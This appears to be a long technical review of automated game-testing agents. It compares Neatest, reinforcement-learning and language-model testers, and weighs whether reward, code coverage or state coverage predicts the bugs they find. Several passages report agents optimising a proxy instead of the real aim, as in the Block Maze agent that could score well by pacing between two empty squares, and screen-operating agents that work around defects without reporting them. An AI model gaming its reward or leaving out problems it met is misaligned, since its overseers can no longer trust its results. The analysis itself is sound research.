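The advantage of about seven percentage points over code targets depends largely on which games were included. Van Cuyck and colleagues chose these eight games from those where simple goals had given weaker results. With detailed goals for these eight and simple goals for the other five, average coverage over all 13 games is about 87.8%, only 2.5 points above code targets. Among the eight, the whole advantage comes from *CatchTheDots*, *CreateYourWorld* and *FruitCatcher*. Detailed goals did slightly worse than code targets on average in the remaining five of the eight. The eight-game average also uses only the best model for each game, but this made little difference because only *CreateYourWorld* had results for two models.

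In *WhackAMole*, adding intermediate targets more than doubled coverage. When the only target was 30 points, no repetition produced a network that could reach it reliably, and coverage was 37.0%. With the detailed model, which had targets of 1, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20 and then 30 points, coverage was 80.6%. The single target already gave some guidance, since a network that scored 20 points was closer to it than one that scored 10. But with the intermediate targets, Neatest had to find a network that scored one point in ten games out of ten before it moved on to four. Van Cuyck and colleagues explain that intermediate targets favour networks that make steady progress over ones that were lucky in a particular game.

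On average, the *WhackAMole* networks reached only about three of the seven targets (six points), and they never won. Coverage therefore more than doubled with modest skill. Van Cuyck and colleagues write that their detailed models improve coverage "by just playing the game better", which fits this game if "better" does not have to mean winning. It fits *FruitCatcher* less well, because detailed goals raised coverage there from 84.0% to 89.3% while the number of repetitions won fell from 14 to 11.

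Tests with similar branch coverage can also differ in the gameplay they exercise. In *Pong* and *WhackAMole*, training on code targets and training on gameplay goals led to almost the same branch coverage, but the tests trained on gameplay goals reached more of the situations in the tester's model, and more consistently. A tester who wants to check long rallies in *Pong* would therefore have reason to prefer the tests trained on gameplay goals.

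### A maze where distance misleads

In *CreateYourWorld*, the player starts on the left of a maze and has to touch an orange door on the right to reach the next level. The code for that level runs only when the player touches the door, so when Neatest targets this code, it measures branch distance as the straight-line distance from the player to the door, ignoring the wall between them.

Suppose the wall is 200 pixels from the door and the player has to climb 150 pixels to get over it. A network that walks straight into the wall and stays there finishes 200 pixels from the door. A network that climbs to the top of the wall finishes 250 pixels away, so it scores worse and selection favours the stuck network, even though the one that climbed is closer to getting past the wall.

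Van Cuyck and colleagues found that Neatest never reached the second level in 30 repetitions when its goal was to reach code. When its goal was to finish the level, it reached the second level every time, and branch coverage rose from 56.2% to 73.7%. The second goal gives every failing network the same score, however close it gets to the door. A network that climbs the wall is therefore as likely to have offspring as one that walks into it, and eventually a descendant gets past the wall. Van Cuyck and colleagues conclude that giving no guidance worked better in this game than giving bad guidance.

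An agent can still reach the door despite the misleading score. Feldmeier and colleagues reported that the original Neatest reached the next level in three of 30 two-hour searches. *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (Feldmeier and Fraser, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which it did so in seven of ten searches, each lasting ten hours. The experiments used different settings, so we can't tell how much the extra time helped, but both show that a code target can sometimes work here.

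Feldmeier and Fraser kept the distance score in that experiment and added novelty as a tiebreaker. When two networks had the same score, Neatest preferred the one whose game ended in a less familiar state. With this change, all ten searches reached the next level, and average statement coverage rose from 79.5% to 82.7%. They chose the game because they expected novelty to help, so the result shows that novelty can help but not how often testers would need it.

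Removing the guidance works only if a network can reach the goal by luck often enough. In *PokeClicker*, many branches depend on which menu is open, and the game stores the menu's name as text. One wrong name is no closer than another, so most networks get the same score. The score doesn't mislead the search, but the search still makes little progress. The novelty tiebreaker raised statement coverage in this game only from 45.8% to 48.0%.

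A tester can also replace the bad guidance with better guidance. Van Cuyck and colleagues placed waypoints above the wall on either side, so that climbing counted as progress, and ended a game if the network took more than two seconds to reach the next one. This brought coverage to 77.0%. It also saved enough time for Neatest to try about 14,000 networks in five hours instead of 1,800, so the waypoints may account for only part of the gain. Adding side goals that aren't needed to finish the level (a coin, a sign and another character) brought coverage to 79.3%.

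### When skill is needed and when it is not enough

Skill is necessary when a condition becomes true only after a player has succeeded for some time. *FruitCatching* is the clearest example. In the 2022 experiment, random inputs never won it and covered 69% of its statements, while Neatest won every time and covered all of them. More often, only a small part of the code depends on winning. *Learning by Viewing* (Feldmeier and Fraser, 2023) trained networks partly on one-minute recordings of a person playing eight games. Average wins rose from 14.5 to 21.4 out of 30, but statement coverage rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%. That increase still covered almost a third of the statements previously missed, and Neatest took 52 minutes to match the coverage it had previously reached after five hours.

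Networks that learn from a good player do not always play well. In *FlappyParrot*, the player presses a single key to make a bird rise between pipes, and has to wait for the right moment to press it. The recordings contained the key presses but not the pauses, so the networks learned to press the key all the time. They won four repetitions instead of ten, and coverage fell by one percentage point. Recordings of good play also contain few examples of losing, and the code for losing needs testing too.

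Skill is not enough when a branch depends on something a successful player has no reason to do. *Dragons* has branches for every combination of two arrow keys, but players don't need these combinations to win. Networks whose goal was to play for fifteen seconds succeeded in every repetition but covered only 65.2% of the branches. With code targets, Neatest covered 95.2%, because each uncovered key combination could become its own target.

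The CA2 results, from outside Scratch, are similar but less clear, because its agents aimed to reach particular functions rather than a high score. In *Crafter*, the agents with the highest average return also covered the most functions, but among lower-scoring agents, return and coverage were only weakly linked. When Adaikkappan and colleagues compared two simpler learning methods without the call stack, one had more than twice the return of the other (3.63 against 1.62) but slightly lower function coverage (80.7% against 81.2%).

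Some branches, such as the late delivery in `deliver_dish`, need skill and a departure from good play at the same time.

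## Do testers built on language models have the same blind spot?

Testers built on language models seem to have much the same blind spot when their only instruction is to finish a task. In the most direct experiment so far, five models planned runs through the quests of a cooking game, and every run took the easiest ending. Instructions to explore or to look for bugs can lead these testers further off the happy path, but almost nobody has measured how much extra code they reach that way.

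### How a language model tests a game

A large language model already has general knowledge of kitchens, quests and locked doors, so it can attempt an unfamiliar game straight away, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn each game by playing it many times. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, describe Buddy, a tester they built at Riot Games from commercial models with no further training.

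At each turn, the model receives a written description of the situation, including nearby characters, the items it carries and the state of the quest. It can also request a screenshot. It then picks a command like "talk to this character", or writes a short program that combines several commands. The game carries out the command and returns the result, including failures such as walking into a wall. If something looks wrong, the model files a ticket with what it expected, what happened and whether the problem stops play. Buddy finished both quest lines of an unpublished role-playing game without a walkthrough in 12 of 14 recorded attempts.

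This loop contains no reward, and the model does not change during the test, so it is not gradually pushed onto the highest-reward route as a reinforcement-learning agent is. But it also does not go through the clumsy early games in which such an agent burns onions and tries to deliver dishes without a plate. A model that has already learned that food belongs on a plate may never make that mistake, which would leave the code that handles it untested from the first run.

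### How task completion gets back in

Testers built on language models are usually instructed to complete the task. In those 14 attempts, Buddy's instruction was simply "win the game". A model that follows that instruction well has no more reason to deliver the wrong dish than an agent that earns 200 points for delivering the right one.

Completion can also decide when a run stops. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents TITAN, a tester for online role-playing games. The algorithm printed in the paper checks for task completion after each action and ends the run once the task is complete. Under this rule, a chef could try to deliver an unplated dish only before making the correct delivery. In Buddy, the goal also keeps the agent going. If the model ends its turn too early, the software prompts it to continue or to declare the goal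 complete.

Finally, developers judge these testers by how often they finish their tasks. Nobody trains the model on its success rate, but a developer who uses that rate to choose between prompts will tend to reject one that makes the agent wander. Wang and colleagues defend this priority by arguing that a studio can't rely on an agent that often gets stuck, however clever its exploration.

A test built around completion may leave out failure altogether. To save time, Maniar and Banatt made the player invincible and let it win every fight instantly in most of their runs, so the code for running low on health or losing a fight had little chance to run. In a separate run with normal combat, the agent did things an invincible player would not need to do. It fled from bandits with 5 of its 110 health points left, went back to the castle, bought a helmet and some poison, and hired two allies before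 trying again.

### Finishing tasks and visiting states

TITAN's developers, who include researchers at NetEase, tested it on ten tasks from each of two commercial games. They measured coverage as the share of distinct abstract states that a tester visited, apparently out of all the states the different testers found between them. Experts defined these states by choosing the features that mattered, such as location, current objective and nearby characters, and grouping numbers into ranges, so any health level below 20% counted as "low".

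Wang and colleagues compared TITAN with an agent that used the same model, GPT-4o, without TITAN's extra parts; with their own version of Wuji, which combines rewards for winning and exploring; and with three professional testers who were new to both games.

| Tester | PC game: tasks finished | PC game: states covered | Mobile game: tasks finished | Mobile game: states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
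| TITAN | 96% | 72% | 94% | 74% |
| Plain language-model agent | 84% | 50% | 82% | 70% |
| Wuji | 74% | 63% | 90% | 48% |
| Human testers | 100% | 27% | 100% | 41% |

The human testers completed every task but visited the fewest states. Judged by completion alone, they would be the best testers in the table. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since they played each task three times while the automated testers had five runs, and they were focused on finishing efficiently. Still, it shows that a perfect completion rate is a poor measure of the states a tester has visited.

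TITAN's design helped it achieve wide coverage. The system keeps a map of visited states, remembers earlier runs, and steers the model away from actions that have led nowhere. When progress stalls, the prompt asks for actions that explore untested states or paths. Without the component that does this, coverage in the PC game fell from 72% to 55%, while task completion fell only from 96% to 90%. That component also helps the agent recover when it is stuck, so the drop in coverage can't be attributed solely to no longer asking it to explore. The plain agent had no such help and still covered 70% of the states in the mobile game, so a language model does not always keep to a narrow route, although the agent may have reached some of the extra states by getting lost.

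The tasks contained bugs that the developers already knew about and the testers did not. TITAN found 15 of them, Wuji nine, the plain agent seven and the human testers five. A second table in the paper lists ten for the plain agent, seven for Wuji and three for the human testers, but TITAN leads in both tables.

TITAN also found four new bugs. In one, an item could be used from the inventory or with a button on the screen, and only the button froze the game. Wuji always used the inventory, so it never triggered the freeze. In another, a quest to defeat six enemies sometimes counted as complete after five. Wang and colleagues suggest that TITAN exposed this by breaking off the fight to do something else, whereas the human testers defeated all six. About 30% of TITAN's reports were false alarms.

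### Score, level and lines of code

*Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest* (Zhao and Tang, 2025) is unusual in measuring code coverage. Its tester, LAP, plays *CasseBonbons*, an open-source game in which players swap neighbouring sweets to line up three of the same colour. LAP converts a screenshot of the board into a grid of numbers, asks OpenAI's o1-mini model for moves, and sends the swipes to an Android emulator. Zhao and Tang also treat the game's score and level as measures of testing, because they think higher values suggest "more thorough testing".

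They compared LAP with three other tools over 150 rounds. The runner-up was LIT, which derives rules from a recording of a person playing:

| Tool | Score | Level | Lines run | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAP | 27,520 | 8 | 79% | 5 |
| LIT | 14,560 | 5 | 75% | 1 |

All four measures rank LAP first, but the size of its lead varies. It scored 89% more points than LIT but ran only four percentage points more of the code. The ranking of the other two tools is also consistent. A reinforcement-learning agent with eight minutes of training scored little for most of the test, yet its line coverage started at 46% and rose to somewhat below LIT's. Much of the code therefore runs whether or not the player scores well. A tool that tapped the screen at random scored nothing and ran 3–5% of the lines, mainly because its taps often missed the start button.

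These results come from a single game, and Zhao and Tang do not say whether the five crashes came from five different faults or what was in the 21% of lines that LAP missed. The prompt is one reason to suspect that some of the missed lines handle unusual moves. It tells the model to act as an experienced tester, but it also recommends the most powerful swaps. All 15 of its examples end in a successful match, and none encourages the model to try a swap that the game should reject.

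### More than one way to finish

A tester can look beyond the shortest solution and still consider only successes. *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMEGQT, which is designed mainly to check quickly whether a quest can be finished. Enhong Mu also led work on SMART, in which a language model writes the subgoals and a reinforcement-learning agent plays.

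In LLMEGQT, the language model also plans the play. It breaks a quest into subgoals several times, is told not to repeat an earlier plan, and turns each plan into actions. The system tries these actions in the game and records every change of state in a graph. It then searches the graph for several short routes from the start of the quest to its completion and prioritizes those that add new states or transitions.

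Such a search tends to discard steps that trigger error handling. A rejected delivery leaves the game's state unchanged and only makes the route longer. The system may run the rejection code while exploring, but the routes it keeps for testing are unlikely to trigger that code.

Its coverage measure has a similar limit. Mu, Li and colleagues chose three targets for each stage of a quest, all of them states or actions on the way to completing it. Even so, reliable completion left many targets uncovered. With GPT-5, the system finished all ten runs of each of these hard quests:

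| Quest | Runs finished | Targets covered |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing game, five stages | 10 of 10 | 52% |
| Cooking game, hard | 10 of 10 | 67% |
| *Minecraft*, three stages | 10 of 10 | 56% |

Random play covered only 4% of the targets in the five-stage quest because it never got far enough. In the easiest role-playing quest, it covered 89% and GPT-5 covered 78%, even though random play finished seven runs and GPT-5 finished ten. The language model's advantage came from reaching the later stages.

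The experiment with five models comes from Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models*. Smoke testing is a quick check that new content works at all. Their system, ENDWEAVER, asks the model to list different ways of completing a quest before it plans the steps of each. In a version of *Overcooked*, every quest had an easy, a medium and a hard ending, ranked by the number of actions required:

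| Tester | Runs finished | Easy ending | Medium ending | Hard ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENDWEAVER with GPT-4o | 100% | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| The same, without planning in levels | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 56% | 89% | 9% | 2% |

Like GPT-4o, the four other models took the easy ending every time when they planned the whole quest at once, finishing in about 26 steps. By this measure, they kept to the happy path even more strictly than the reinforcement-learning agent, which earned 1,000 points for finishing and lost 20 for each wrong delivery.

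The perfect completion rate partly reflects the method, because ENDWEAVER records many attempts and selects its final test runs from the successful ones. This selection does not explain why all the successes were easy endings. However, the simpler version lacked both the list of different methods and the prompts about which kind of ending to aim for, so Cai and colleagues cannot say which of them produced the variety. All five models are also old. Even the hard ending is a success, so these percentages don't show whether the tests burned an onion.

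### Asking for bugs

The instruction is easy to change, and *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of 30 small games, changes it. Its prompt tells the agent that its job is "not to finish the game as quickly as possible" but to expose bugs. A run lasts for a set number of steps, up to 500, and the score is the share of 124 known bugs that the agent reports, so completing the game neither ends the run nor raises the score.

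In one of the games, the player is supposed to collect three fragments of a key, combine them and unlock a door, but a bug makes the game accept two fragments. A player who collects all three first will never notice. Another bug appears only when the player drops an object and looks around the room, which isn't necessary to win.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 48% of the bugs when it had the design documents and source code, and 35% when it could only play. More time helped, particularly with bugs that the agent could recognise only by remembering much earlier events, and it was still finding more of these as it approached 500 steps. An agent can therefore miss half the bugs even when it is not asked to win. Jiang and colleagues did not run the same agent with an instruction to finish the game, so their results do not show how much the different prompt helped. Their list of bugs also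 began with reports from a testing agent, which human experts then checked, so it probably contains few bugs that such agents overlook.

Newer models do better on a similar test, though the scores are not directly comparable. Maniar and Banatt planted one bug in each of 48 quests or groups of quests and asked Buddy to complete them while reporting any problems. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 bugs, or 65%. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted, and none of its reports was a confirmed false alarm. Some of the planted bugs required unusual play, such as destroying an item that a quest needs, while others, such as wrong directions, were on the main route. Maniar and Banatt give a single detection rate for all bug types, so it is unclear whether the missed bugs were mostly off the main route.

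An agent can also encounter a bug and fail to report it. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in phone apps. It notes that developers usually optimise screen-operating agents to complete tasks, so an agent that presses an unresponsive button looks for another way to reach its goal, and may assume that it pressed the wrong spot. All 143 tasks in the study led through known defects, and the prompts asked for defect reports, but the best ordinary agent detected the defect in only 17% of tasks on a single attempt. Adding deliberate checks and a separate step to decide whether the app or the agent was at fault raised this to 28%. The improved system also used additional models, including GPT-4o, which may account for some of the gain.

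Buddy shows that an agent can work around a fault and still report it. In one run, the agent got stuck between a cart and a rock, eventually freed itself and resumed the quest. The system lets the agent file a ticket about such a problem and keep playing.

### Personas and replays

Some developers vary the instruction by giving the model a character to play. Maniar and Banatt told one agent to finish the game through heroic conquest and another to avoid unnecessary conflict. The first fought the Goblin King, the second negotiated with him, and they completed different quests on the way. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* (2026) describes similar differences between three sessions with an alarm-clock app and argues that only the personas could have produced them. Neither example includes a coverage figure. An agent playing a peaceful hero is still trying to win, so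 a persona may lead to a different happy path and leave the error handling untested.

Any variety in an agent's play can disappear when a studio turns its run into a regression test. After Buddy succeeds, another model converts the record of play into a script that repeats the quest on later versions of the game without a language model. The conversion removes the exploration and information gathering. One script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes. A script like this can quickly show that an update has broken the quest, but it will not revisit the places where the original agent got lost, retreated or tried something that failed.

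### The missing code coverage

Of these game testers, only LAP has a code coverage measurement, and it counts lines, so it can hide untested branches. The other studies count abstract states, targets, endings or bugs. None of the studies compares which branches run when the same model is told to finish and when it is told to explore.

According to *ARIA* (2026), the phone-app testing tool LLMDroid lets a fast conventional tester explore an app and uses a language model only when growth in code coverage slows. The model then chooses the functions most likely to open unexplored paths. A game tester could also use code coverage this way, although the probes that measure it would slow a large game down. Buddy might tolerate the slowdown better than a scripted test with strict time limits, because Buddy waits for the result of each command before choosing the next.

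## Which measure best predicts the bugs a test finds?

In the few studies that compare the measures directly, the number of different game states an agent visits has correlated most closely with the number of bugs it finds. That evidence comes from only six games, and in one of them the researchers planted the bugs in a way that almost guaranteed the result. Structural coverage, unlike score, shows which code a test has missed. But it is a poor predictor of which of two agents will find more bugs, so a tester who wants to compare agents on that basis has to count the bugs each one finds.

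### From running a fault to reporting it

A test finds a fault only if the faulty code runs and does something wrong that the oracle detects. Coverage measures only whether the code ran.

Suppose a game gives the player a bag with 20 slots, numbered 0 to 19, and uses this function when the player picks something up:

```
def pick_up(item, bag):
    slot = min(bag.count, 19)
    bag.slots[slot] = item
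    bag.count = slot + 1
```

The function should refuse a twenty-first item, but instead it overwrites the item in the last slot. When an agent picks up its first apple, all three lines of the function's body run. The body has no branches, so the function's coverage is complete from then on. But the fault appears only when the bag is full. Even then, nothing crashes and the player can keep moving, so an agent that checks only for crashes and stuck states doesn't report it.

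The programmer left out a check. Coverage measures the share of existing code that a test runs, so it cannot count the missing branch.

The chance that one game exposes a fault is the product of three chances:

P(found) = P(code runs) × P(goes wrong, if it runs) × P(noticed, if it goes wrong)

Suppose an agent picks something up in every game but picks up a twenty-first item, which overfills its bag, in only 2% of games. If its oracle detects half of the lost items, the agent finds the fault in 1% of games. More coverage cannot raise this rate, because the agent already runs the pickup code in every game. A perfect oracle would double the rate to 2%, while overfilling the bag in every game would raise it to 50%, even with the original oracle.

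State coverage can reflect the second factor, but only if the tester's states distinguish a full bag from one with room to spare.

### Seventy-six bugs in five commercial games

GBGallery, released in 2022, is a database for comparing test agents on real bugs. Its developers, who included NetEase staff, searched the records of five of the company's games: a basketball game, a tower-defence game, a tank battle and parts of two online role-playing games, one of them *Justice*. They chose 76 bugs that NetEase had already fixed and put them back into the games, with a separate switch to turn each one on or off. They also wrote checks that detect when one of these bugs occurs, so noticing a bug is much easier than in ordinary testing.

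They gave five testers 12 hours on each game and repeated every test five times. One tester played at random. Two were reinforcement-learning agents: DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and A2C, which trains a policy together with an estimate of how promising each situation is. The fourth was A2C with a curiosity reward, and the fifth was Wuji, built by Zheng and colleagues. These are the averages:

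| Tester | Statements run | Branches run | States visited | Bugs found, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 55% | 50% | 43% | 11.4 |
| DQN | 53% | 49% | 45% | 14.2 |
| A2C | 57% | 49% | 42% | 12.6 |
| A2C with curiosity | 56% | 50% | 52% | 17.2 |
| Wuji | 55% | 52% | 50% | 17.6 |

(The printed average for random play's statement coverage is 60%, but its results in the five games average 55%.)

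Plain A2C ran the most statements but found fewer bugs than any other trained agent. With curiosity added, it covered almost the same amount of code but visited more states and found about five more bugs.

Code coverage hardly distinguishes these testers, because they mostly ran the same code. It often stopped growing within the first 30 minutes of a 12-hour test. In the tank game, one shot at an enemy runs most of the code for bullets and distances, and later shots add very little. The code for ending a round and raising the difficulty runs only after a win. Some of the bugs were wrong numbers in data files, such as the strength of an attack, rather than errors in the code. A test could run every line that used such a number without the coverage figure indicating a problem.

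GBGallery's developers measured how well each kind of coverage predicted bugs with Kendall's τ, which compares the testers two at a time. A pair agrees if the tester with higher coverage also found more bugs. Without ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

so τ is 1 if coverage ranks the testers exactly as bugs do, and −1 if it ranks them in reverse. They reported these values:

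| Game | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | State coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fever Basketball* | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| *Justice* | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| *A Chinese Ghost Story* | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| *Tower Defense* | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| *Tank* | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The paper concludes that statement and branch coverage are weak indicators of how thorough a game test is, and that state coverage is more closely related to finding bugs. The exception is *Tower Defense*, where Wuji visited the fewest states but found more bugs than every other tester except A2C with curiosity.

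The evidence for preferring states to branches is weaker than it looks in the table. With only five testers, τ would come out at 0.6 or higher about 12% of the time even if coverage had nothing to do with bugs. The τ values also do not match the averages published alongside them. With five testers and no ties, τ has to be a multiple of 0.2, so neither 0.33 nor 0.73 is possible for *Fever Basketball*. Calculated from the published averages, with an adjustment for ties, the mean τ over the five games is about 0.5 for states, 0.4 for branches and almost zero for statements. Unless the developers used unpublished data, their results are strong evidence only against statement coverage.

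The individual bugs are more informative than the correlations. In *Tower Defense*, random play alone found two bugs that appear when the player destroys every tower. The displayed attack strength stays at 10 instead of dropping to 0, and the tower level does not reset. The trained agents earned reward for building towers and lost reward for destroying them, which discouraged them from ever clearing the map. In *Justice*, random play found four bugs that the trained agents missed. These occur when the player could already finish the task, and the trained agents tended to finish it and collect the reward.

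Other bugs took skill to find. Two involved abilities that players in *Tower Defense* can use only in the last 45 seconds of a game, and only trained agents found these two bugs. Across all their runs, the five testers together found 40 of the 76 bugs.

### Reward, states and bugs in one maze

*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* recorded reward, line coverage, state coverage and bugs found for each agent. The agents explored *Block Maze*, a grid of 20 by 20 squares containing 25 planted bugs, and found a bug by reaching its position. They gained 10 points for reaching a gold coin, lost 1 point for an invalid move and lost 0.01 for any other move.

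The study compared seven agents, using DQN, A2C and PPO from three software libraries. These are their averages over ten test runs of four million steps each:

| Agent and library | Average reward | Lines run | States visited | Bugs found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Stable-Baselines | −0.29 | 96% | 45.5% | 19.0 |
| A2C, Stable-Baselines | −0.30 | 96% | 45.5% | 18.9 |
| DQN, Tensorforce | −0.32 | 96% | 8.8% | 0.3 |
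| PPO, Tensorforce | −0.52 | 96% | 44.4% | 18.1 |
| A2C, Tensorforce | −0.72 | 96% | 45.5% | 16.9 |
| DQN, Stable-Baselines | −0.96 | 96% | 9.3% | 3.0 |
| DQN, Keras-RL | −0.97 | 96% | 9.9% | 3.2 |

The agent with the highest reward found the most bugs. But the agent with the third-highest reward earned almost as much and found practically none, while the A2C agent from the same library earned far less and found 17.

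The reward was a poor predictor of the bugs found because no agent ever reached the coin, so it measured only how often an agent made invalid moves. An agent could score very well by walking back and forth between two empty squares. Some of the bugs were in invalid positions, such as inside the maze's obstacles, and an agent lost a point for finding one of these.

Line coverage was the same for all seven agents, so it could not rank them, but it could still show what the test as a whole had missed. Most of the uncovered 4% was the code that checks whether the player has reached the coin and then ends the game. A tester who looked at those lines would have learned that no agent had tested winning.

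The number of states an agent visited closely tracked the number of bugs it found. In a shorter test of 10,000 steps, ranking the seven agents by states visited gave the same order as ranking them by bugs found. Three agents had rewards that rounded to −0.40 in that test, but they found 4.2, 5.2 and 6.6 bugs.

This close match is partly circular because states and bugs in this maze were both positions, so an agent that visited more states was bound to find more bugs. If the bugs had been like the one in `pick_up`, counting positions would have been little help.

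### More branches without more faults found

If branch coverage were a good predictor, agents that aim for branches should catch more faults than agents that aim for statements. Sohail and colleagues, who compared the two aims in 25 Scratch games, also tested this with mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain one small deliberate change. In `deliver_dish`, for example, changing "not equal" to "equal" in the recipe check would make the game accept wrong dishes and reject right ones. A test's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

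Neatest's trained networks serve as their own test oracles. One way they detect a mutant is by registering network activity far outside its usual range. Sohail and colleagues tried more than 200,000 mutants. Networks trained on branch targets detected 72.15% on average, and those trained on statement targets detected 72.57%, so the extra two percentage points of branch coverage did not improve detection. The branch-trained networks did raise slightly fewer false alarms, 20.65% against 22.40%, so Sohail and colleagues consider them the more precise testers.

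The averages hide large changes in both directions:

| Game | Branch coverage, statement targets | Branch coverage, branch targets | Mutation score, statement targets | Mutation score, branch targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LineUp* | 90.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| *Dragons* | 49.7% | 52.8% | 40.2% | 33.9% |
| *CatchTheDots* | 90.8% | 89.1% | 84.7% | 91.8% |
| *SnowballFight* | 75.9% | 83.0% | 63.8% | 77.9% |

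Across all 25 games, the correlation between the change in branch coverage and the change in mutation score is only about 0.1. Branch targets produced a statistically significant gain in coverage in eleven games, and the mutation score rose in five of those and fell in six. In *LineUp*, branch targets brought coverage to 100%, but the networks detected fewer mutants. In *CatchTheDots*, coverage fell slightly and detection improved.

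The oracle probably accounts for some of this. In *LineUp*, the false alarm rate fell from 42% to 35% as the mutation score fell, and in *CatchTheDots* both rose. A network that flags games more readily catches more mutants but also wrongly flags more bug-free games, regardless of its coverage.

### The dispute over coverage in ordinary software

Researchers have argued for decades about whether coverage predicts the faults that tests find, mostly using programs that are much easier to test than games. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They assembled 31,000 test suites of fixed sizes (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on) by drawing at random from the developers' own tests. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected.

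Suites with higher coverage generally detected more mutants. But they also tended to contain more tests, and a larger suite has more chances to detect a mutant even if the extra tests run no new code. Suite size could therefore be a confounding variable that raises both coverage and detection, making them look more closely related than they are. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation dropped to between low and moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find neglected parts of a program, but not as a target for the quality of a test suite.

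The number of tests has most of the predictive value, according to *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021), a summary for working programmers.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) dispute the reasoning behind this result in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They compare it with another 2014 study, of 250 Java projects, in which statement coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants detected. Adding project size as a stand-in for the number of tests did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes had already objected to that finding, arguing that coverage and size are so closely linked that once a statistical model includes one, the other may explain nothing more.

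Chen and colleagues argue that test suite size is not a confounding variable and that experimenters should not hold it fixed. Developers usually write more tests to cover more of the program, so adding tests is how they raise coverage. For example, covering all six branch outcomes of `deliver_dish` takes at least four deliveries. A researcher who compares only pairs of deliveries never sees the function fully covered, and so cannot find out how much full coverage helps to find bugs.

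Chen and colleagues also built test suites for 231 real faults, adding a test whenever it increased coverage. Suites with higher coverage were more likely to detect the fault and contained more tests, as both sides of the dispute would expect.

If a studio is deciding whether to test a game for longer, rising coverage is a good sign, and it matters little whether the additional bugs are found by reaching new code or by playing more. A studio choosing between two agents will normally give them the same amount of time, which is closer to the comparison of equal-sized suites, where coverage predicted bugs least well. GBGallery's testers also had equal time, and their statement coverage was almost no help in ranking them.

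The Java results should transfer to games only loosely. Developers write most such Java tests to check a particular result, so those tests include their own oracles. A game-testing agent, however, may run a line many times without checking anything the line computes.

### How to judge a test agent

The most direct way to judge a test agent is to plant faults in a game and count how many the agent reports. Old bugs from the studio's own records are the most realistic, but putting them back is slow. GBGallery, a collection of such bugs, took more than six person-months to build. It also leaves out many bugs because the code had changed too much or the bugs involved payments, so even a collection of real bugs is not representative of what goes wrong.

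Mutants take far less work to produce, since a program can generate thousands of them. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared them with 357 real faults in five Java programs. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that mutant detection correlated with real fault detection more strongly than statement coverage did. A later study of 231 of those faults found only a weak correlation when it compared test suites of equal size. Changes to code also cannot imitate a missing collision box or a wrong number in a data file, so a tester has to plant those bugs by hand.

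The choice of faults can decide which agent looks best. If every fault lies on the way to finishing a quest, the agent that finishes most reliably will come out ahead, and if every fault is tied to a place on the map, the agent that explores most will. A fair set would include faults that require skill, faults that require a foolish move, and faults that depend on quantities, like the one in `pick_up`.

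For each planted fault, the tester should record whether the agent ran the faulty code, whether that triggered the fault, and whether the agent reported it. These records show whether to improve the agent's oracle, as when it triggers 15 faults but reports only five, or the way it plays, as when it triggers only five. Running the agent on a clean copy of the game also shows how many false alarms it raises.

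Every comparison should include random play. In GBGallery, 12 hours of random play found 11.4 bugs and plain A2C found 12.6, so training added about one bug. A2C's result would have been hard to interpret without the random tester.

The agents also need equal budgets that include training. Even with equal budgets, the ranking can depend on how long the test runs. In *Block Maze*, the A2C agent from Stable-Baselines came second in the long test and fourth in the short one. Testers should therefore use the amount of time the studio would really spend. If an agent needs probes in the code, the time it loses to them should count towards the budget.

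Several runs with different random seeds are necessary because a single run may have been lucky. If two agents were equally good, every run of one would still beat every run of the other 10% of the time with three runs each, and less than 1% of the time with five runs each. Smaller differences need more runs, and the Neatest experiments used 30.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A studio gives four testers 12 hours each on a game with 20 planted faults, half of which depend on quantities such as a full bag:

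| Tester | Quests finished | Branches run | Planted faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for finishing | 98% | 61% | 5 |
| Rewarded for new code | 90% | 94% | 8 |
| Rewarded for new states | 62% | 70% | 11 |
| Random play | 6% | 35% | 4 |

Ranking the three trained agents by faults found gives the exact reverse of their ranking by quest completion. Branch coverage is highest for the second agent, which ran nearly all the code but seldom with a full bag. If most of the faults had been in error-handling branches, that agent might well have found the most.

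Coverage and success rate are still worth reporting with the fault count because they help explain it. The third agent left 30% of the branches unexecuted, so the studio knows it could not have found any faults there. The success rate shows whether an agent missed a late fault because it never got far enough.

A studio that can afford two testers should choose the second for the bugs it finds that the first misses, and this may not be the tester with the next-highest total. In four of GBGallery's five games, random play found at least one bug that none of the trained agents found.

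## What general problem with proxy objectives does this illustrate?

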